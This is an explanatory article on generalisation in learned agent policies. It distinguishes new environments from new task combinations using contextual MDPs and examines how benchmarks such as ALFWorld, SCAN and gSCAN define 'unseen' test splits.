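# New environments and new task combinations: two kinds of generalisation in learned policies

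## Policies, tasks and environments: the background

In machine learning, a policy is a learned rule that maps an agent's observations and instructions to its next action. The agent can be a robot, a figure in a simulator or a language model that types commands. Suppose a household policy has learned one chore in a few dozen kitchens, which is to go to an object, pick it up, carry it somewhere else and put it down. In one test, the policy must do the same chore in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the counters are in different places and the mugs have a different shape. In another, it stays in a familiar kitchen but is told to put two mugs on the shelf, so it has to go back for the second mug after putting down the first. The policy has already learned each step of the two-mug chore, but the sequence is new.

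New environments and new task combinations are different tests of a policy, and passing one does not guarantee passing the other. A policy that recognises mugs in any kitchen may still stop after putting the first one down, because all its training runs ended at that point.

The environment is the place the agent acts in, with its layout, objects and appearance, and the effects that actions have there. The task is what the agent has to bring about there. Tasks that share a sequence of steps form a task type, such as "heat an object and put it somewhere", and each step is a subgoal. In environment shift, the agent faces familiar task types in environments absent from training, as in the new kitchen. In task shift, it faces a task type absent from training, as with the two mugs. Robots outside the laboratory meet both. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues,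 2026) describes machines that run into novel situations and unanticipated combinations of tasks and constraints, and no designer can list all of these beforehand.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give it five parts:

- $S$, the set of states. In a kitchen, one state fixes where the agent stands, where every object is and whether the fridge door is open.
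- $A$, the set of actions, such as "move ahead" or "pick up".
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the transition function: the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R$, the reward function, which attaches a number to each step. A simple choice for a chore is 1 at the moment of completion and 0 at every other step.
- $p(s_0)$, the distribution of starting states.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the mug is on the table, it makes no difference how it got there.

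A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected return, which is the total reward from a given moment onward. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes the return as $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps from now is multiplied by about 0.39.

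In this framework, an instruction can define the reward. "Wash the mug" and "heat the mug" may share a kitchen, a set of actions and a transition function, and differ only in which outcomes are rewarded. Formally separating the environment from the task takes more care than this example suggests.

A household agent rarely has access to the full state. It cannot see the room behind it or the inside of a closed drawer. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this by adding a set of observations and a function that produces an observation from each state. The policy then acts on observations, but a single observation may leave out something that matters, such as the contents of a cupboard the agent opened six steps ago. Designers therefore give the policy memory. Santana mentions two common ways to do this: giving the policy the last few observations together, or using a recurrent network,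 whose internal state carries a summary of the past from step to step.

### Learning from demonstrations and from trial and error

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. Such an expert may be a planning program or a person with a joystick. The simplest version is behavioural cloning, which splits the expert's demonstrations into pairs of state and action and treats each pair as a labelled example. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average of $-\ln \pi(a \mid s, \theta)$ over those pairs. The penalty for a pair is about 0.1 if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

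A well-known weakness of behavioural cloning is that the demonstrations cover only the states the expert visited, and the expert seldom makes mistakes. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. The robot then sees something that no demonstration contained, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, and the errors can compound. A policy can drift into unfamiliar states this way even in the training kitchen, with no change to the environment or the task.

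One remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner acts, an expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken, and these labelled states join the training data. The method needs an expert who can give a useful action for any state the learner reaches, but in some household states no such action exists. For example, if the task is to put a clean apple in the fridge and the learner has just sliced the only apple, the expert has no correct action to give.

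Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The agent tries actions, collects rewards and shifts its policy towards behaviour that earned more. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a trial-and-error search for the policy with the greatest long-term reward. The search takes many attempts. *PACE* (2026) cites a training recipe for language-model agents on one household benchmark that runs 150 rounds of 128 attempts each, about 19,200 in all. If the only reward comes at the end of a chore, most early attempts may earn nothing, and the agent learns little from them.

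Either method can train a monolithic policy, in which one network handles every task and environment in the same way, or a modular policy, which selects or combines separate parts for each case.

### What a test holds out

Researchers divide their material into a training split, from which the policy learns, and a test split, which they hold out. If both splits come from the same source, the test is in-distribution. Kirk and colleagues give the example of Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels are generated by a program. The policy trains on 200 levels and is then tested on levels from the full range the program can produce. If the test split comes from a different source, the test is out-of-distribution. The standard example is a policy that trains in simulation and then runs on a physical robot.

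The generalisation gap is a policy's performance on training conditions minus its performance on held-out conditions. A policy that acts at random does equally badly on both, so its gap is about zero. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues recommend using the gap only as a supplement to test performance.

"Out-of-distribution" means that something changed between training and test, but not what changed. A claim that a method "generalises out of distribution" therefore means little without knowing what was held out of training, and recent robotics papers use the term, or a close variant, for quite different things. In *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), the tasks stay the same while the backgrounds, clutter and particular objects are new. In *SC3-Eval* (2026), the table and objects stay the same, but the robot has to swap which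 objects go to which destination. In *RoboScape-R* (2025), which uses the term "out-of-domain", a policy that learned to put a lemon on a plate and a peach in a bowl has to put the lemon in the bowl. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) applies the label to twelve packing tasks that are not in the training set.

Zero-shot and few-shot describe how much help the policy gets before the test. Under the zero-shot rule in Kirk and colleagues, the policy gets no further training in the test conditions and no data from them. In a few-shot test, it first gets a handful of demonstrations or practice attempts from the test condition. For a language model, those demonstrations can be given in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Environment shift and task shift can each be tested zero-shot or few-shot.

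### ALFRED and ALFWorld

Two related benchmarks illustrate these distinctions. The first, *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), is a set of household chores in AI2-THOR, a 3D simulator with 120 rooms, 30 each of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. A planning program produced 8,055 demonstrations, which average 50 actions each. Crowdworkers then described each demonstration at least three times, giving 25,743 instruction-trajectory pairs. Each instruction has a one-line goal ("Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker") and a list of step-by-step directions. The planner had full knowledge of the room, but the agent sees only what its camera shows, so its problem is partially observable.

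ALFRED has seven task types: Pick & Place, Pick Two & Place, Stack & Place, Clean & Place, Heat & Place, Cool & Place, and Examine in Light. Tasks are made up of eight types of subgoal: go to, pick up, put, clean, heat, cool, slice and toggle. The average task has 7.5 subgoals.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns ALFRED's scenes into text games that run in parallel with the 3D simulator. It keeps six task types and drops the tasks that involve slicing or portable containers, including all of Stack & Place. The agent reads a description and types a command. *Learning How to Remember* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example in which the agent must examine an alarm clock with a desk lamp. The agent goes to the desk, reads what is on it, takes the alarm clock, goes to a side table and switches on the lamp there. Heating an object takes a single command in the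 text game, whereas in the 3D simulator the agent has to open the microwave, put the object in and start it.

The main score on both benchmarks is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task. In ALFRED, for example, an episode of "put a hot potato slice on the counter" scores 1 if any heated potato slice is on any counter at the end, and 0 otherwise. A second measure gives partial credit for each condition met.

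Success rates from different papers do not always measure the same thing. *EVOKE* (2026) allows an ALFWorld agent 50 actions per game, while *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (2026) allows 30. That difference can matter, because *PACE* finds that about a tenth of the reference solutions in the five task types it uses take 33 actions or more. Averaging methods also differ. *EVOKE* distinguishes micro success, the share of all games in which the agent succeeds, from macro success, the average of the success rates for the six task types.

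Both benchmarks come with official "seen" and "unseen" test splits, and these words refer to rooms. ALFRED's training data cover 108 rooms. Its seen splits reuse rooms from that group, and its unseen splits take place in the remaining twelve, four for validation and eight for the final test. In ALFWorld, a seen game repeats a known combination of task type, object, receptacle and room, with the objects in other places, in other numbers or with another look. An unseen game always takes place in a room absent from training. When Shridhar and colleagues write of "unseen" tasks in the ALFWorld paper, they mean new instances of the same six types, as their own counts make plain:

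| Task type | Training games | "Seen" games | "Unseen" games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick Two & Place | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| Pick & Place | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Clean & Place | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Cool & Place | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Heat & Place | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Examine in Light | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| All | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

ALFWorld's unseen set has only 134 games, so one game changes the overall score by about 0.7 percentage points and the Pick Two & Place score by nearly 6. The games come from ALFRED's validation data, so all of them appear to be set in four rooms.

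ALFWorld's software names the two sets "eval_in_distribution" and "eval_out_of_distribution", according to *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). On this benchmark, "out-of-distribution" means new rooms. This usage has persisted, and in November 2026 *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* used the unseen games as the official out-of-distribution split.

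*Modular Networks for Compositional Instruction Following* (Corona, Fried and colleagues, 2020) points out that in ALFRED, too, every evaluation trajectory follows a sequence of subgoals that also occurs in training. The official splits therefore include the new-kitchen test but no version of the two-mug test. Moving two objects is one of the trained task types, and in ALFWorld it has more training games than any other. To use it as a test of task shift, researchers must first remove those games from the training data.

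## New environment or new task: drawing the line

ALFWorld labels every game with a room and a task type, so it is easy to hold out either one. Most settings have no such labels. A household robot may learn to heat mugs in microwaves with buttons and then have to use a microwave with a dial, and it is not obvious whether the dial makes this a new environment or a new task. Deciding requires a formal description of environments and tasks.

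### The contextual Markov decision process

An MDP describes one kitchen with one chore. Kirk and colleagues use a contextual Markov decision process, or CMDP, to describe a collection of kitchens and chores. A CMDP adds a variable $c$, the context, which takes a value at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. In Procgen, the context is the random seed from which the program builds a level. In a household simulator, it would specify the room, the placement of the objects and the chore.

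Written out, a CMDP is

$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s' \mid c), p(c)).$$

Here $S'$ is the set of underlying states, $C$ is the set of contexts, $p(c)$ is the probability of each context, and $p(s' \mid c)$ is the distribution of starting states in context $c$. The function $\phi$ turns the state and the context into an observation from the set $O$. The transition function $T$ and the reward function $R$ also take the context as an input. The full state is the pair $(s', c)$, and $T$ gives zero probability to any step that changes $c$. Fixing $c$ leaves an ordinary MDP, or a POMDP if the policy sees only part of the state. The context can affect everything in that MDP except the action set $A$, which Kirk and colleagues assume is the same in every context. To test generalisation, a researcher chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts.

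Kirk and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example. The journey the passenger wants determines the reward. The location determines the starting states, the road surface affects the transitions, and the weather and light affect the observations. This suggests writing the context as a pair, $c = (e, g)$. The environment part $e$ covers starting states, transitions and observations. The task part $g$ covers the reward and the instruction, since the instruction is usually the policy's only way to learn what the reward is. For the car, a new city or an icy road is a change in $e$, and a new destination is a change in $g$.

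Existing benchmarks vary $e$ far more than $g$. Of the 55 benchmark environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the starting states, 29 the observations and 19 the transitions, while 20 vary the reward. Ten vary only the observations and nine only the starting states, but none varies only the reward.

### The grid of environments and tasks

Now list the environments down the side of a grid and the tasks along the top. Each cell is one pair $(e, g)$, and training covers some of the cells. Suppose a policy has learned to heat a mug in kitchens 1 and 2, and to wash a mug in kitchen 1 only. A test can then fall into one of five cases:

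| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| Trained pair | Heat a mug in kitchen 1 |
| New pairing of a familiar environment and a familiar task | Wash a mug in kitchen 2 |
| New environment, familiar task | Heat a mug in kitchen 3 |
| Familiar environment, new task | Put two mugs on the shelf in kitchen 1 |
| New environment, new task | Put two mugs on the shelf in kitchen 3 |

A new pairing of an environment and a task that both appeared in training is neither environment shift nor task shift, but the policy can still fail on it. If kitchen 2 appeared only with heating tasks, the policy may have learned to go to the microwave whenever it is in that room, whatever the instruction.

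When both the environment and the task are new, a failure is hard to interpret. Suppose a policy scores 90% on the pairs of kitchens and chores it was trained on, and 30% on new chores in new kitchens. Either change could have caused the 60-point drop, and telling which requires testing each one separately. If the policy scores 85% on familiar chores in new kitchens and 35% on new chores in familiar kitchens, the new chores cause most of the drop. This is why the SynPo experiment on modular policies, covered later, used a similar grid of familiar and new environments and tasks.

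A researcher cannot always pair every environment with every task. For example, a policy cannot heat a potato in a bathroom with no microwave, so that cell of the environment-task grid has to stay empty.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and recombination

A new environment can be slightly new or very new, and so can a new task. Kirk and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with a simulator whose friction and gravity are adjustable. In training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The policy never sees both below 1 together. There are then three kinds of test:

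- Interpolation stays inside what training covered, for example friction 0.75 with gravity 1.
- Extrapolation uses a value outside the trained range, for example friction 0.2.
- Recombination uses values that each appeared in training but never together, for example friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5. Kirk and colleagues use the term "combinatorial interpolation".

They also define combinatorial interpolation geometrically, as the contexts inside the convex hull of the training set (the smallest shape without dents that contains it). Their example falls outside the hull, which is a triangle where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, because its values add up to only 1. The definition based on separately trained values is more useful for household chores, since "wash" and "heat" are not numerical values.

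Most of the standard examples change the environment, not the task. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, vary the length of a pendulum, the engine power of a car and the body mass of a four-legged robot. They point out that a test can require interpolation along one dimension and extrapolation along another. In a kitchen, a counter height between two heights seen in training would be interpolation, and a counter higher than any in training would be extrapolation. If all the high counters in training were in bright rooms and all the low ones in dim rooms, a high counter in a dim room would be recombination.

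Few features of a task have a natural order. The number of objects does, so a policy trained on moving one mug and three mugs interpolates when it has to move two, and extrapolates when it has to move five. Verbs, objects and destinations are categories, so there are no values between them to interpolate. Generalising over them means either recombining values seen in training, as when a policy that learned "heat the mug" and "wash the apple" has to heat the apple, or extrapolating to a value that never appeared, such as the verb "slice".

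Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation on an ordered feature to be easiest, followed by new combinations that involve categories, then extrapolation on an ordered feature, with a category value that training never included hardest. They see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement-learning policy to generalise correctly to such a value without some form of prior knowledge. If the ranking is right, a large environment shift may be harder for a policy than a small task shift. A fair comparison of environment and task shifts therefore has to use the same type of novelty for both.

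### Hard cases

The split between $e$ and $g$ identifies what changed, but not whether the agent has to act differently. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) provides a test for that. It starts from a base task for a robot arm, such as "put carrot on plate", and classifies each change by its effect on the policy's inputs and outputs. A change is visual if the initial camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently, and it can be all three at once.

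Replacing a familiar mug with one of unfamiliar shape changes the environment but not the task, because the instruction and the condition for success stay the same. The same is true of repainting the mug. But Gao and colleagues class a new colour as a purely visual change and a new shape as both visual and behavioural, because the gripper may have to hold the mug differently. If no training episode included a suitable grip, the new environment also requires a new primitive.

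The microwave with a dial is harder to classify. The instruction is still "heat the mug" and the reward still depends on a hot mug, so only the transition function has changed. That makes it a new environment by the definition of the CMDP's two parts. But tasks of one type share a sequence of steps, and the dial changes that sequence. The robot faces a new combination of familiar steps if it learned to turn dials while setting an oven timer, or a new primitive if it has never turned a dial. The answer also depends on the interface, since the dial would make no difference to the policy in ALFWorld's text game, where heating is a single command. The most accurate label for this case is a new environment with a changed procedure.

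For websites, where to draw the line depends mainly on what counts as an action. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan et al., 2026) treats shopping on Amazon and shopping on eBay as the same domain because the tasks are similar, though not identical. On the grid, buying the same item through unfamiliar menus is a new environment with a familiar task, provided the agent clicks and types on both sites. An agent that uses commands specific to each site has a different action set on each, which the CMDP does not allow. A researcher could fix the formalism by pooling all the commands into one large set, most of which would do nothing on any given site, but the policy would still have had no reason to use the second site's commands in training.

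In the last case, something blocks the usual route, such as a chair in the doorway. This is a change of layout, so it again belongs to the environment. If there is another door, "go to the sink" is still the right subgoal and the agent only needs a different path. If the agent has to push the chair aside first, the chore has an extra step. Gao and colleagues classify clutter that affects behaviour as both visual and behavioural, but their taxonomy covers only short tasks and leaves out changes in the order of subtasks, so it does not distinguish the detour from the extra step.

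Rewording an instruction does not create a new task, because a task is what the agent has to bring about. Changing "pick up the carrot" to "pick up carrot" gives the policy wording it has not seen before, but the reward stays the same.

### Is the line only a convention?

A critic could say that there is no real difference between a new environment and a new task, because the full state in a CMDP includes the context, so the goal is part of the state just as the fridge's position is. Some researchers make no distinction in practice. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid world of four rooms joined by doorways. The context consists of the agent's starting position and direction, the location of the goal and the placement of the doorways. They call all of this the "task" and use "task" and "starting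 state" interchangeably, so a new room layout and a new goal are both new tasks.

Gao and colleagues draw the line in yet another place. Their formal definition of a task includes the distribution of starting states, so moving the carrot to the other side of the table creates a new task. Under the split into $e$ and $g$, the same move changes the environment, and the mathematics doesn't determine which definition is right.

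The critic is correct that the line is a choice. It depends on the training set, because kitchen 3 is new only if nobody trained the policy there, and on how the environment is described. ALFWorld's "seen" games are trained pairs if an environment is just a room, but they take place in new environments if the description also includes the exact position of every object. Once a researcher has fixed the training set and the description, though, writing the goal into the state changes only the notation, and the same combinations of $e$ and $g$ are still missing from training.

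Scoring new environments and new tasks separately also helps to predict which tests a policy will fail. Suppose policy A can find mugs in any kitchen but always stops after putting the first one on the shelf. Policy B can carry out any sequence of familiar steps but has memorised where everything is in its training kitchens. Each gets 50 one-mug episodes in new kitchens and 50 two-mug episodes in familiar ones. A succeeds in all the one-mug episodes and fails all the two-mug ones, while B does the reverse. Someone who pools the results under "new starting states" sees a score of 50% for both policies and can't tell which episodes either will fail. With separate scores, they can predict that A will fail at two-mug tasks and B will fail in new kitchens.

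The two policies also need different training data. Kirk and colleagues expect a policy to cope better with a new number of familiar objects if the number varied during training. Training policy A on another hundred kitchens with one mug each would not teach it to go back for a second mug.

Weltevrede and colleagues draw another important distinction, between test states that are "reachable" in training and those that are not. A state is reachable if some sequence of actions from a training start has a non-zero chance of leading to it. A policy that acts optimally in every reachable state must also be optimal in any test that starts from one, because no action leads out of the reachable set. There is no such guarantee for unreachable states. In the four-room world, the agent can walk and turn but cannot move a doorway or the goal, so a new starting position in a trained layout is reachable,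 but a new layout is not.

Agents in a four-room world trained on 40 starting states and were then tested on two further sets of 40. One set changed only the agent's position and direction, while the other also moved the doorways into a layout absent from training. Agents that explored for longer during training did better on both sets, although their training scores were about the same. Neither set changed the goal locations, so on the grid both are new environments with familiar tasks, yet the guarantee covers only the set with the trained layouts. "New environment" is therefore too broad a category to represent a single level of difficulty.

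### What "unseen" means in published work

Authors often leave the description implicit, so the same word can refer to different parts of the grid. For example, ALFWorld's official unseen split always has the same 134 games, and only the wording used to describe them differs.

Some papers describe the games by their rooms. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* does this, as does *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which renames the seen and unseen splits "Familiar" and "Held-out" layouts, probably the clearest names available. *MPO* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the unseen set as one "with new tasks". *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) combines the two, describing new task instances in unobserved environments. Liang and colleagues state that the rooms never appear in training, but refer to "unseen tasks" in their results.

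*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) gives yet another interpretation, task variations with a "novel mechanism or object", and applies it to both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text-based laboratory with 30 types of school science task. "Novel mechanism" is misleading for ALFWorld, since all six task types in the unseen games also occur in training.

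In ScienceWorld, "unseen" means the task changes. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a policy that trains on boiling water and then has to boil lead. The instruction names a new substance, and that substance behaves differently when heated, so both $g$ and $e$ change. Results tables often put ScienceWorld and ALFWorld side by side under the same heading. With Xiong and colleagues' planner, the language model GPT-4o earned an average reward of 67.8 out of 100 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks and 93.3 on unseen ALFWorld games. The overall average of 79.4 combines these scores with those from the two seen splits. It is fine as a summary of performance, but it doesn't measure any one kind of generalisation.

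Other researchers use "unseen" for different sets of games. *NeSyPr* (2025) re-splits ALFWorld's 3,554 task instances and has an unseen set of 1,369 "entirely novel tasks", about ten times the size of the official one. That phrase by itself could mean new rooms, new objects or new task types. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains on four of the six task types and tests on the other two, Cool & Place and Pick Two & Place. Its "unseen tasks" are new task types, so its test measures task shift.

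In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) report that their fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 94.1% of the time on ALFWorld's unseen games, compared with 89.6% for the rule-based expert. But ALFWorld's official test split, like ScienceWorld's, contains no new group of tasks, so they made a similar change, dividing the task groups into an easy set for training and a hard set for testing.

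### What "environment" means in published work

The word "environment" varies even more in scale. Kirk and colleagues use it for an entire CMDP, such as one Procgen game with all its levels. They call a single level an "environment instance" or, interchangeably, a "task". Ferraz and colleagues also use "environment" broadly, to mean the whole of ALFWorld with its fixed rules of interaction. Their unseen tasks in the same environment can include heating an object when the agent has only learned to clean.

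In research on language-model agents, an environment is often a complete benchmark. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, study five: a web shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a grid world and ALFWorld. Each has its own observations and actions, and an "unseen environment" is any of the four the agent was not trained on. *GEM* (2025) uses "cross-environment generalization" to describe training a model on Sudoku and evaluating it on other reasoning problems. Transfer between whole benchmarks, whose results come in a later section, does not fit on the grid because the CMDP assumes a fixed action set.

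Liu and colleagues define this usage formally. Each environment $e_i$ has its own set of tasks $\mathcal{T}_i$, which they split into a training part and a validation part. Testing on the validation part is "in-domain", and only testing in a different environment is "out-of-domain". By that definition, a new kitchen and a new chore in ALFWorld are both in-domain, but the new kitchen is out-of-distribution under ALFWorld's own labels. Two papers could therefore use the same 134 games and report opposite kinds of generalisation, each consistent with its own definitions.

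Liao and colleagues call an environment "unseen" if the agent being evaluated has not interacted with it before the evaluation. In their system, however, several agents collect experience in different places and contribute to a shared memory. An agent can therefore enter an "unseen" environment with access to what another agent learned there.

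## What counts as a new composition of familiar parts

The two-mug chore is a new arrangement of familiar steps. If no training task involved a knife, however, a policy can't slice bread by rearranging what it has learned. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) defines compositional generalisation as the ability to solve unseen problems by composing familiar ones. The definition doesn't specify what the parts are or which ways of combining them count as new.

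### Five meanings of "compositional"

The idea comes from the study of language, where the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and its grammar. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, found that researchers used "compositional" for several different properties, and separated five of them. They wrote their tests for networks that turn one string of symbols into another, but each has a counterpart for an acting agent:

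- Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts that never appeared together in training. A policy that has heated mugs and washed apples should be able to heat an apple.
- Productivity is the ability to handle sequences longer than any in training. A policy that has moved one or two mugs should be able to move six.
- Substitutivity is robustness to synonyms. "Rinse the mug" should lead to the same actions as "wash the mug".
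- Localism means working out each part separately before combining them. To test for it, a researcher can compare what the policy does when told "heat the mug" with what it does for the same words inside "heat the mug and put it on the shelf".
- Overgeneralisation means applying a rule to an exception. Suppose the demonstrations heat all food in the microwave except eggs, which go on the stove. A policy that microwaves an egg has made a mistake, but Hupkes and colleagues treat such mistakes as evidence that a network has learned the rule and hasn't just memorised each case.

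Only systematicity and productivity require a new task. Substitutivity concerns only the wording, while localism and overgeneralisation concern how the policy produces its behaviour. In a kitchen, strict localism can even be a flaw, because "heat the mug" on its own can end with the mug still in the microwave, but a longer chore that includes this step needs the mug in the agent's hand.

Researchers still use the list of five properties. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) tests language models for four of them and skips localism, which its models have by construction.

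### New compositions and new primitives

For an agent, a task can be a new composition in at least five ways:

| What is new | Tasks in training | Test task |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Wash an apple, then cool it | Cool an apple, then wash it |
| Length | Wash an apple and serve it; heat an apple and serve it | Wash an apple, heat it and serve it |
| A repeated step | Put one mug on the shelf | Put two mugs on the shelf |
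| Pairing of action and object | Heat a mug; wash an apple | Heat an apple |
| Constraint | Carry a plate slowly; carry a mug | Carry a mug slowly |

These kinds of new composition can overlap, since the two-mug chore is also longer than the one-mug chore. A new pairing of action and object doesn't change the sequence of steps, so heating an apple and heating a mug would be the same task type in ALFRED. A benchmark that holds out whole task types therefore doesn't test new pairings.

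Training included all the parts in every row of the table. A new primitive is a step that no training task included. A policy that has never sliced anything can't produce a sliced apple by rearranging going, picking up and heating. It needs to learn slicing from demonstrations, by trial and error, or from some other source, such as a language model's pretraining.

What counts as a primitive depends on the level of description. At the level of motor commands, slicing is a sequence of arm movements, and almost any task is a new composition. Distinguishing new compositions from new primitives therefore requires a fixed list of steps, such as ALFRED's eight subgoals.

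A composition of familiar steps can still be difficult. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, represent each task as a graph in which each node is one use of a skill and each arrow passes a result to a later node. They distinguish chains that repeat one skill, chains that mix skills, and graphs that branch and merge. Making an egg sandwich would be an example of the last kind, because the cook has to prepare both the toast and the egg before combining them.

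One study trained a small language model to edit data structures such as lists and search trees. One version was trained on single operations and another on whole sequences. The first improved at single operations but gained little or nothing on mixed chains of operations, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on long branching tasks. The second did much better on all three kinds of composition and mostly matched the first on single operations. On tests that needed skills absent from both kinds of training, such as handling data in several dimensions, training on sequences helped only modestly.

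### How many combinations there are

Eight types of subgoal can form $8^4 = 4{,}096$ sequences of four and $8^6 = 262{,}144$ sequences of six. ALFRED's training set has seven task types, so it seems to cover almost none of these sequences.

But an agent could not carry out most of these strings, such as "put, put, put, put". Suppose the agent can pick something up only when its hand is empty, can put, clean, heat, cool or slice only while holding something (a knife, for slicing), and can go somewhere or toggle a switch at any time. If it starts with an empty hand, only 425 of the 4,096 strings are possible under these rules. In 73 of those, the agent picks something up and finishes with an empty hand, but some of these are still pointless, such as picking up a mug, putting it down and toggling a lamp twice.

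Dividing the seven task types by the 4,096 strings doesn't give a meaningful measure of coverage, because the task types differ in length and the count ignores objects. Pick & Place takes four subgoals (go to, pick up, go to, put), but Heat & Place takes six. Heating a mug and heating an apple count as the same string. The count does show that sequences multiply so fast with length that no training set can include them all, but it doesn't show how many of them a network needs to see.

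### SCAN: composition without an environment

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, directly measured generalisation to new combinations of familiar parts. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" means jump, jump, and "jump left" means turn left, jump. SCAN has no environment that could change. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then write out the actions.

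When training included a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. A network trained on 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the others right, but accuracy fell to about 54% with 2% and 5% with 1%. Sparse coverage is therefore not a great obstacle if the gaps are random. However, the random test is fairly mild, because even at 2%, every test command without an "and" or "after" had also appeared in training, so the new commands mostly joined two familiar parts.

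The networks did far worse when the commands left out of training followed a pattern. In one test, the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. In another, training included "jump" only by itself, along with every combination of "walk", "run" and "look", and the test used commands such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% right.

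Accuracy can depend much more on which combinations are missing from training than on how many. The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the networks had seen the action of turning left in many contexts, because it also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". In training, jumping occurred only in answer to the single word "jump". With eight combined "jump" commands added to training, accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3%. It rose to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32.

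The length test mixes greater length with a missing combination of words, so the 20.8% can't be put down to length alone. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that the training set contains no command of the form "walk around left thrice", because that phrase alone takes 24 actions. About 80% of the test commands include this form. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) used an easier test, with new combinations of words such as "jump", "around" and "right" that were all familiar from other combinations. According to Hupkes and colleagues, the networks generalised considerably better on this test but still didn't learn the underlying rules.

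### gSCAN: the same question in a grid world

Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, gave the commands a world to refer to. In gSCAN, an agent moves around a grid of coloured circles, squares and cylinders. Which object is "the small circle" depends on the other circles present, and a heavy object takes two pushes to move one cell. Their baseline was a recurrent network with a visual encoder. A year later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, ran a general-purpose transformer on most of the same tests. The scores are the percentage of action sequences that are entirely correct:

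| What the test adds | Recurrent baseline | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| New arrangements of objects, familiar commands | 98 | 100 |
| Calling a yellow square "yellow" | 55 | 100 |
| A red square as the target | 24 | 99 |
| A target to the south-west | 0 | 0 |
| Calling a medium-sized circle "small" | 35 | 99 |
| Pushing a heavy square known only from pulling | 93 | 100 |
| "Cautiously", after one demonstration | 0 | 0 |
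| "While spinning" together with "pull" | 23 | 22 |
| Sequences of more than 15 actions | 2 | not tested |

The first row is the closest test here to a new environment. Each of its commands appeared in training with more than 170 other arrangements of objects, and both networks handle a new arrangement almost perfectly. The baseline's scores on the other tests range from 0 to 93%, so its success with new arrangements is a poor guide to how it handles new combinations. The transformer has no part designed for composition, yet it avoided several of the baseline's failures, so those failures were not a limit of neural networks in general.

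The south-west test is hard to classify. Its commands are familiar and only the target's position is new, which makes it a new environment with a familiar task. But to reach the target, the agent has to walk west and then south, or the reverse, and it never combined those moves in training. Ruis and colleagues found that it usually walked all the way in one direction and then failed to turn.

On the test that pairs "pull" with "while spinning", the transformer's agent ended up in the right place 88% of the time, so its main difficulty was combining a familiar verb with a familiar adverb. "Cautiously" is closer to a new primitive. It means looking both ways before each step, which is hard to learn from one demonstration. Even with 50 demonstrations, the baseline got only 4.6% right.

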